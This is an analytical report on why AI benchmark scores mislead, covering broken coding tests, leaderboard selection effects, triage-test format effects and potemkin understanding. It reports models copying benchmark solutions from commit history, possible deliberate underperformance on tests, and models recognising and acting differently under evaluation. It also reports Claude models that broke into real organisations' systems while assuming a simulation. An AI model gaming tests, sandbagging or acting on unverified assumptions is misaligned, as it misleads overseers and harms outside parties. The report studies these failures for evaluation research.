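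The best score on the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In mid-June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped the test from its coding index. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that it did so because some models had copied the solution from the project's commit history, the stored record of every change to the code. Cleaning the training data would not have prevented this, because the models found the solution during the test. Epoch AI deletes the later history before it runs SWE-bench Verified and also cuts off network access.

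OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, engineers reviewed the tasks, five to each, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. As before, some tests were too strict or covered requirements missing from the description, and some descriptions were misleading. In an example from The Decoder, the instructions specified one space but the test required two. OpenAI also found lax tests, which pass incomplete work. In July 2026 it put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

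Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays the complaint that OpenAI retracted its endorsement of the benchmark just after xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook its model. OpenAI did have a stake in this, since its GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, against 64 to 84 on other tests. But a test that expects two spaces where the instructions call for one is faulty regardless of OpenAI's motives, and Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark weeks earlier for a different reason. The timing is a fairer target for criticism, because companies choose when to audit and have little reason to look hard at a benchmark on which they are winning.

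### What a score of 80.3% contains

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken one scores 70%. A score of 80.3% therefore includes at least 10.3 points from broken tasks. The minimum depends on whose count is right:

| Who judged the tasks | Broken | Score for solving every sound task | Least that broken tasks add to 80.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 72.6% | 7.7 points |
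| OpenAI's overall estimate | about 30% | 70% | 10.3 points |
| Engineers | 34.1% | 65.9% | 14.4 points |

Some of these points come from lax tests, which are easy to pass without cheating. Lax tests made up 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. A model that passed all of them would still need roughly 4 or 5 more points from tasks broken in other ways, which it could pass by luck, by guessing the project's habits well, or by knowing the original fix.

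Broken tasks can account for at most 30 of the 57 points gained over eight months, a little over half. If the 80.3% includes every broken task, the other 50.3 points must come from sound tasks, which means the model solved 72% of them. Eight months earlier, when the best score was 23.3%, models had solved at most a third of the sound tasks. Sound tasks therefore account for at least 27 points of the gain. Leaks and copying might explain some of those points, because a model can also copy the answer to a sound task.

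Overly strict tests lower scores, while lax tests and leaked solutions raise them, and these errors do not necessarily cancel out. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 70 are sound, 20 have tests that are too strict and 10 have tests that are too lax. Model A solves 60 of the sound tasks, passes 2 of the strict tests by luck and passes all the lax ones, for a total of 72. Model B solves 50 of the sound tasks, but it has memorized enough of the original fixes to pass 15 of the strict tests, and it also passes all the lax ones, for a total of 75. Both totals look plausible, but they rank Model B first even though it solves fewer of the sound tasks.

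Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be especially useful here because it would replace the bounds above with a measurement. Audits are also getting easier, because the models that make a benchmark less informative can help inspect it.

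### Questions that no model has seen

The most direct check for contamination is to ask new questions. Liang and colleagues built a system called ArxivRoll that makes a test every six months from newly posted scientific papers. A program takes a passage and asks the model to put its shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing ones or pick the sentence that comes next. Once the models have taken the test, it is published and never used again. For a public benchmark and a fresh one in the same field, with scores P and F, the measure of overestimation is

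2(P − F) / (P + F)

A model that scores 80% on the public benchmark and 40% on the fresh one gets 2 × 40 / 120, or about 0.67, and a model with equal scores gets zero.

Putting sentences in order is a different skill from solving the mathematics problems in a public benchmark, so a model could do worse on the fresh test even if its training data contained none of the benchmark's problems. The gap between the two scores is therefore more useful for comparing models, since a model with a much wider gap than the others deserves suspicion. The fresh tests do seem to measure something general, because their rankings of models had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.76 with those of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, where 1 would mean the same order.

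Private code is another source of unseen questions. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and software on tasks from company code that had never been public. The best combination, which used Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8% of the tasks, less than half the top score on SWE-bench Pro. But the test has only ten tasks, and they may be harder, so we cannot attribute the difference to leaks.

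### Choosing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena was meant to avoid fixed questions. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a strength πᵢ and puts the chance that i beats j at πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points beats it about 64% of the time.

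Singh and colleagues examined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models in spring 2025. If a company publishes the highest of N noisy scores, the published score will on average be too high, even if all N versions are equally good.

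To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two somewhat different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated a company that tests many versions, but their paper gives inconsistent results, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

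In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena correctly replies that the simulated gain depends on how much spread between versions the researchers assumed. It estimates the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the effect fades as new votes come in after release. It also notes that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

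The overlap does not refute the criticism, because selecting the best score favors the lucky end of the margin, but it does help show the size of the effect. The margins were about 20 points either way, and if they are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high on average. A lead of that size corresponds to winning 53% of votes, which is a small difference in quality but can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

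When the versions really differ, the best one may deserve its score, and LMArena argues that helping companies find it is a good thing. But the version that does best on the Arena may not be best at other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. The version trained without any won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the Arena, while the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, the score slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that a model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result doesn't establish how people would vote. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the model still improved a lot on one kind of test and not at all on another. People may also prefer a persuasive wrong answer when they vote.

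*The Leaderboard Illusion* was written mostly by researchers at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and the operators depend on the leaderboard's reputation, so both sides have a stake in the dispute. LMArena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may use it, but Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory doing so. LMArena did promise one useful change. If a company tests more than 10 versions at once, the released model's score will count as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes.

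### Whether rankings survive

It is surprising that benchmarks have been useful at all, given how many ways scores can go wrong. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on the subject, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts nearly every standard complaint about them, including gaming and Goodhart's law. Statisticians had advised researchers to lock their test data away, but researchers put it on the internet and competed on it for years, and the field still made enormous progress.

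The competition also settled arguments. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark on which simple statistical methods matched the most advanced AI of the day, which contributed to a loss of funding. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, and most of the field changed direction.

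Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over from one test to another even though scores do not. Models that did better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, generally also did better on ImageNet. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

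A model's test score can be thought of as the sum of its ability and a bonus from exposure to the test. If every model gets the same bonus, the scores are too high but the ranking is still right. This was roughly the situation with ImageNet, where everyone trained on the same pictures. Developers of language models choose their own training data and often keep it secret, so the bonus can differ between models and make the ranking wrong.

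*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 models trained before and after November 2023, by which time developers had begun to mix test-like material into early training. For the same amount of computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on tasks similar to those in the tests, and the newer models' lead disappeared.

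On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no apparent advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models seem to have had more practice with that format, and leaked answers alone would not explain this pattern.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found something similar for mathematical reasoning. Specially trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model had a reported average lead of 27 points over the original. Wang and Heckel trained every model, including the original, on one solved problem, then rewarded it for agreeing with its own most common answer to each test question. After this practice, most of the lead vanished, though models trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. So some of the reported gains were real, but many came from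 familiarity with the task. The practice might also have taught the original model some new reasoning, which would make its starting ability look greater than it was.

Giving every model the same training before a test can partly restore agreement between benchmark rankings. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.52 for the models as released, so two benchmarks disagreed on about one pair in four. After every model had received the same training for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, which means two benchmarks disagreed on about one pair in eight.

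This is good evidence for Hardt's view, but the repair has limited use. It requires access to a model's internals, which the companies behind most leading models don't give to outsiders. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters. The repair also measures what a model could do after further training, so it is more useful to a company planning to adapt a model to its own work than to a person who will use the model as it comes.

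So the defence of rankings fails when developers have prepared unequally for the test or when the differences between models are smaller than the effects of luck and selection. Both conditions are common among the leading models. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another test in its index, GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Claude Opus 4.8, although neither model had changed. Hardt himself also points out that adding weak models to a benchmark made of many tasks can change the order of the strongest ones.

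Even a perfect ranking of models doesn't show what each one can do. OpenAI needs to know that when it uses evaluation results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. For this purpose, a test so strict that it rejects correct solutions may be worse than a leaked one. A leaked test can inflate a model's score and lead a buyer to waste some money, but an overly strict test may lead a safety assessor to conclude that a model lacks an ability it has.

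## When the form of the test changes the result

Even a test with sound questions and no leaked answers has to present its questions and accept answers in some form. Premise 3 of the argument from score to use is that this form does not produce the result. A 2026 dispute over one medical statistic shows how badly that premise can fail.

### Half of all emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its advice on how urgently a patient needs care (triage). They published their results in Nature Medicine as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

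They wrote 30 medical cases in two versions, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. Each of these 60 case descriptions had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether someone such as a friend had played the symptoms up or down, and whether something like poor insurance made care hard to get. ChatGPT Health answered all 960 prompts, each in a new conversation.

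For every prompt, ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message, give a brief explanation, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. A meant staying at home, B seeing a doctor within weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. It had to choose even if it would normally have asked the patient a question first. Three physicians on the research team set the correct letter with the help of published guidelines. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

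ChatGPT Health did best on cases of moderate urgency. It recommended too much care in 64.8% of its responses to the mildest cases. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it chose C, a less urgent option than the correct answer, D. This error, called under-triage, is more dangerous than recommending too much care because it can delay lifesaving treatment.

All 64 of those responses came from four vignettes describing two patients, each with and without test results. One patient had an asthma attack that an inhaler had not fully relieved, and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Pooling the two sets would lower the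 under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. The failure on the one asthma patient is well established, but neither percentage measures how often the product misses emergencies, because the cases are not a random sample of the ones people bring to it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test whether a different prompt would have changed the results. They argued that their test was, if anything, lenient, since real patients describe their symptoms less clearly. A trial with 1,298 members of the public, discussed later in this report, gives that argument some support. Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, reported OpenAI's reply that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but other researchers could check part of its reply by changing the form of the test.

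### A letter or a sentence

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the effect of format in two studies. For the first, they wrote 17 cases, including an asthma attack, and gave them to five leading models. In one experiment they changed only the form of the answer to the asthma case, with 25 attempts in each form. When the models had to pick a lettered option, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department, GPT-5.2 chose it in 16% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 24%. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended the emergency department every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both forms.

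The three models recognised the emergency in free text but failed to pick the letter for "Go to the ER now" from a list of four options. This is an evaluation paradox because it is plausible that anyone who recognises an emergency will pick that option, which would mean the models had not recognised it. That assumption holds for doctors but failed for these models.

The other restrictions in the prompt mattered much less. In a smaller experiment on asthma and ketoacidosis, GPT-5.2 got 5 of 10 cases right with or without a ban on outside knowledge, a ban on questions and a word limit. It got all 10 right once it could answer in free text. Nobody has shown why having to answer with a letter has this effect. Related research on small open-weight models, which outsiders can inspect, suggests a possible explanation. Internal signals for medical concepts were active while these models read the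 case, whichever form of answer they had to give, but inactive when they produced the letter.

Across all 17 cases, the models were 6.4 percentage points more accurate when messages were written in a patient's style and answers were free text. An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation "rescues" triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say this is not true in general, because the results of their second study went in the opposite direction.

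In the second study, six models answered the 60 original vignettes, using the version with a white male patient, no opinion from a friend and no barrier to care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had each vignette rewritten, with all the facts kept, as a message a patient might send, and a physician checked the rewrites. Free-text answers have no letter to score, so two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also read each answer and assigned it a letter based on its main recommendation.

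| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers in the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free text, which had removed the failures in the first study's asthma case, now gave the worst results. The findings are compatible because the models' free-text advice differed between the two cases. In the asthma case, they told the patient to get emergency care, so only their letter answers had been wrong. In the original ketoacidosis vignette without test results, they typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or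 checking was impossible.

For a patient with no meter at home, that is advice to go to the emergency department. But the scale has no letter for "today, and straight to hospital if the reading is high", and the judging models had been told to ignore such conditions, so they mostly recorded a C. When the tested models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 attempts. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage on the four emergency vignettes got a C.

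By a rough keyword count, 60% of all free-text answers made the decision to seek more urgent care depend on something the model did not yet know, and 37% asked the patient a question. A model that must answer with a single letter can't respond this way, and a judge grading free text has to reduce such a response to one choice. The 6.4-point gain in the first study is hard to attribute to free text alone, because that comparison also changed the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and some of the patient messages left out measurements.

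Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in the models' advice from a change in scoring. Each form of the test produced new answers, so the models may really have given more urgent advice when they had to choose a letter. The researchers also didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and their 16.7% can't be fairly compared with the original 51.6%, which covers all 16 variants. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four prompts that both studies used. Leaving out variants can change the result a lot. In a side experiment without test results, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department in all eight variants that lacked a friend's opinion, but in only one of the eight that included it. The replication is therefore good evidence that a single figure for under-triage means little without the form of the test that produced it,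 but no evidence that ChatGPT Health is safe.

The form of the test also changes how models rank. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with the original prompt and fifth of six in free text. GPT-5.3 Instant came last in free text, at 74.2%. When a long instruction to reason like a triage clinician preceded the same messages, it scored 90.0%, the highest result in the paper. The same instruction lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 80.8% to 66.7%. Some of this reordering is probably due to chance, since there were only 60 cases and one run of the long instruction. Still, someone choosing a model for health advice could reach opposite conclusions from two reasonable versions of the same test.

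### Disagreement about the right answer

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had a physician on their team read 24 of the free-text answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, without seeing the letters the judging models had assigned. The physician rated 20 of 23 answers as clinically safe. On 15 contested answers, the physician always agreed with at least one judging model about what the answer literally recommended. But the physician's own letter fell within the range the answer key accepted in only 6 of the 15, so most of the remaining dispute was about the key.

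This matters most for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. Ramaswamy and colleagues say this patient belongs in the emergency department (answer D), and in the version with test results they cite rising carbon dioxide in the blood as a sign that breathing may fail. The auditing physician did not think D was the only defensible answer. If the answer key had also accepted C for asthma, the emergency under-triage rate would have been based only on the ketoacidosis case, which had 5 errors in 32 responses, or 16%.

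One physician's view of a small, hand-picked sample is not enough to overturn the answer key. The three physicians who set it agreed closely, but they had all co-written the study and worked from the same collection of guidelines. Outside clinicians may agree much less. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 50 clinicians rated 112 psychiatric vignettes on a similar scale, and two clinicians rating the same vignette chose the same letter only 63% of the time.

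An answer key can also depend on facts that the model never saw. Each vignette had one version with test results and one without, but both had the same correct answer. In one vignette, a man had a sore throat and a mild fever. When the message included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health told him to stay at home in all 16 variants. Without the test result, it told him in 13 of the 16 to see a doctor within 48 hours so that someone could check for strep. Those 13 responses counted as errors, although a careful doctor might well have wanted the same test.

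Other studies of triage found different rates. The 15 chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested under-triaged 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, and 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency. The researchers told the chatbots that the task was psychiatric triage and included every relevant fact in each message. On questions about breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 8% of high-risk responses for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. The cases, models and prompts all differ between these studies, so the rates cannot show whether chatbots are getting better at triage.

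### Models that recognise a test

A medical prompt that asks for a single letter and a confidence percentage is a clue that it comes from a test, since few worried patients would ask for that. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If it does, a model can get the same score on a safety test because it is safe or because it noticed the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may also deliberately underperform on tests of ability, which would make its score too low.

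To measure this awareness, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which were tests. The Decoder reported that the models were good at identifying tests but overestimated how often they were being tested. A model that can spot a test when asked may not have been thinking about it while answering, so other researchers look for suspicion that models voice unprompted. Anthropic found such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), and they were more common when the scenario was strange. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports a different experiment, in which 11 of 15 models voiced suspicion less than 5% of the time under every condition. How often a model voices suspicion depends on how artificial the test looks,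 so it has no single rate.

Models' written answers may also leave out most of their awareness of being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models with a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity. They built the probe from pairs of prompts in which the model was supposedly talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator, then applied it to real conversations and to questions from an honesty benchmark. Given one of each, the probe distinguished them correctly more than 70% of the time in every model, at the layer where it worked best, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet only 0.2% to 6.1% of the models' written answers to the honesty questions showed signs of awareness, and a strong internal signal hardly predicted which answers did.

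Benchmark questions and real conversations differ in subject and style, so the probe may partly have picked up those differences. But the signal seems to grow with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports a regular increase across 15 models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments that edited a model's written reasoning. Removing passages about being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, and inserting them made it less common. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight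 reasoning models. Both results could be right, because the experiments used different models and tasks, and a model has a reason to act differently under test only if it would otherwise do something the tester might punish. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The share of tests a model recognises is therefore a poor measure of how inaccurate its scores are.

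Developers discuss the problem in their system cards, which report how they tested a new model. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, for Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the passage Willison (2025) quotes, the model's output had often included remarks that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess another leading model for the same reason.

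Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, voices awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did. It also reports that the model's internal activity largely separates tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have been modest so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and tells readers to weigh the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. These statements are unusually frank for companies describing their own products, and they leave buyers unsure how much to trust a good safety score.

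### Mistaking the real world for a test

A model can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

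In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described incoming evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps. So it could read the evidence correctly, but not in the middle of a task. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model admitted the possibility more often but mostly carried on. It abandoned its original route only when told outright that it had reached the public internet.

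The incidents differed. A second model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Anthropic initially said, in July, that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now thinks it should not have based such strong claims about belief on what the models wrote, and blames the incidents on biased reasoning and recklessness.

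Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in simulated settings. If so, they may also be careless when their actions have real effects. The company's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this severe, and it has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

### Control against realism

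Anthropic's attempt to reproduce the failure shows how hard it is to test for. In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did this only when they had stated that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was correct, so the result can't show how they would act if they believed the surroundings were real. A more convincing simulation would help, but the only fully convincing version of this exercise so far was the accidental one, which harmed outsiders' systems.

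Triage tests face a milder form of the same dilemma. A fixed message that requires a one-letter answer is easy to score and repeat, but patients don't use chatbots that way. A free conversation is closer to real use, but someone has to judge what the advice amounts to, and the conversation changes with each patient's replies. Every test of advice involves this trade-off between control and realism. It affects arithmetic tests less, because a reply of 7872 means the same thing in any format.

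Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend running a test in several forms and publishing all the results, along with how often the judges disagreed and whether the errors were too cautious or too lax. On their four emergency vignettes, under-triage ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the form of the test. Reporting that range is less quotable than giving either figure alone, but it would stop readers from taking one figure as a fact about the models. It would also make it harder for a developer to pick the most flattering form.

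A single-message test leaves out the patient's reply, even when it is given in several forms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore want tests in which the model can ask questions and get prewritten answers. The ketoacidosis patient would report a blood sugar reading, and the model would then have to commit to an answer. They call this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work. Scripted replies would keep the test repeatable, but they would cover only the questions their writers anticipated.

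The obvious remedy for evaluation awareness is more realistic scenarios, which Anthropic called for after testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Needham and colleagues recommend separately reporting how well a model detects tests. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. However, they controlled the model's training, and the method needs access that outside evaluators seldom have.

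Developers can also draw test prompts from real use. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, OpenAI found in December 2025 that models showed far less awareness of being tested on such material than in its usual pre-release tests. Real conversations have the right form by definition, but they come without an answer key. A chat log records what a patient asked and what the model advised, but developers can't tell from it whether the advice was right unless somebody follows up with the patient.

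## Solving problems without understanding them

Teachers can't ask a student every possible question about percentages, so they ask a few and infer how the student would do on the rest. Premise 4 of the argument from score to use extends this reasoning to language models, holding that a model that passes a test has the understanding the test is meant to measure.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

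The right answer to the rent problem is 7,872. A student who applies the 5 per cent rise to all twelve months, instead of only from July, gets 8,064. One who adds 5 euros instead of 5 per cent gets 7,710, and one who overlooks the rise gets 7,680. If students misunderstand rent rises only in these ways, a student who answers 7,872 understands how rent rises work, and the teacher can expect that student to solve the next rent problem too.

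A model might misunderstand in a way no student does. Suppose it calculates correctly whenever a text contains "per cent" but ignores the rise when a lease describes it as "one twentieth". It would also answer 7,872, but the teacher's conclusion would be wrong.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, made this argument precise. Take the concept of a haiku, a poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables. An interpretation f of the concept is a rule that gives every relevant text, such as a poem or a proposed definition, a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it is not. The correct interpretation is f*, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a minimal set of texts S for which the following is true:

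if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

So a person who gets the keystone right must have the correct interpretation. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get at least part of the keystone wrong. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets the whole keystone right but still interprets the concept incorrectly (f ≠ f*). The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

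Keystones work for models if models interpret concepts only in ways that people do. If models interpret them in other ways, a good mark still predicts how the model will do on other questions from the same source. But it is no longer evidence that the model can do the other things a person with that mark could do, which is usually what an employer or a user wants to know.

### Defining a concept and using it

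Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three kinds of task.

| Task | Example | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether a poem is a haiku | about 28% (guessing gives 50%) |
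| Generate | Write a haiku about friendship that uses the word "shield" | 40% |
| Edit | Fill a gap in a poem to make it a haiku | 40% |

The paper gives the first rate as 0.55, because it doubles the errors in classification so that guessing scores 1.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to supply the last word of the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said that they do not. This is an evaluation paradox because we would plausibly expect anyone who can explain the scheme and tell which words rhyme to be able to complete the poem, as all or nearly all such people can, but GPT-4o failed to do so.

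How much the overall rates show depends on how people would do on the same tasks, which Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. That is convincing for "soft" but less so for some other tasks. In game theory, a model might have to invent a table of payoffs with nine outcomes, no repeated numbers and a fixed number of outcomes that are Pareto optimal (nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). Two models failed every generation task in game theory, but a student who understands Pareto optimality could also make a mistake in building such a table. In psychology, the answer key was the majority view of three psychologists on whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias. The models' classification errors were most common in psychology, and some may be reasonable disagreements with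 the key.

The definition also doesn't allow for occasional mistakes. Taken literally, it implies that a model that misjudges a single poem lacks the concept of a haiku. By that standard many poets lack it too, because people who understand a concept can still miscount syllables.

A definition alone may also be too weak a keystone, since teachers usually want to see a student apply a formula a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required up to four correct classifications, then checked whether the model got ten more right. The share of concepts that passed rose from 19% to 40%. They call this a modest improvement, but ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model that is right 85% of the time, independently on each question, would get all ten right only about 20% of the time.

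Their test of self-contradiction is harder to dismiss because it needs no answer key. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it was an example. If the two disagree, the model has made a mistake. This happened in about 1% of cases for o3-mini and 32% for GPT-4o. In a similar test on questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the grades models gave their own answers differed from the expected grades about 31% of the time. That figure is harder to interpret because the models had written some of the answers to be slightly wrong on purpose, and failing to plant a real error could also produce a mismatch.

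### The generative AI paradox

West and colleagues had described a related gap two years earlier, in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023). They proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work more easily than they learn to understand it, whereas people usually need the understanding first. With g for performance at producing answers to a task t, and u for performance on questions that test understanding, their hypothesis is:

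if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here ε is some reasonably large margin. In other words, a person who writes as well as the model should understand noticeably better.

In the first of two tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers for 13 language datasets and also picked the correct answer from a list. On ten of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking them. Both models showed this pattern on seven of those ten. How well the models picked depended heavily on how difficult the wrong options were. On a summarisation dataset, GPT-4 always found the right summary when the others were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

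In the second test, the models answered questions about texts they had written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. People answered questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. But West and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people could answer such questions about their own writing. Their image experiments are weaker evidence because one system drew the pictures and others interpreted them, so the results cannot show that a single system fails to understand what it creates.

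The proposed explanation is that training directly rewards a model for reproducing text and rewards understanding only when it helps the model do so. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, called the result "a paradox compared to how humans actually operate" in Ananya's Science News article *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*.

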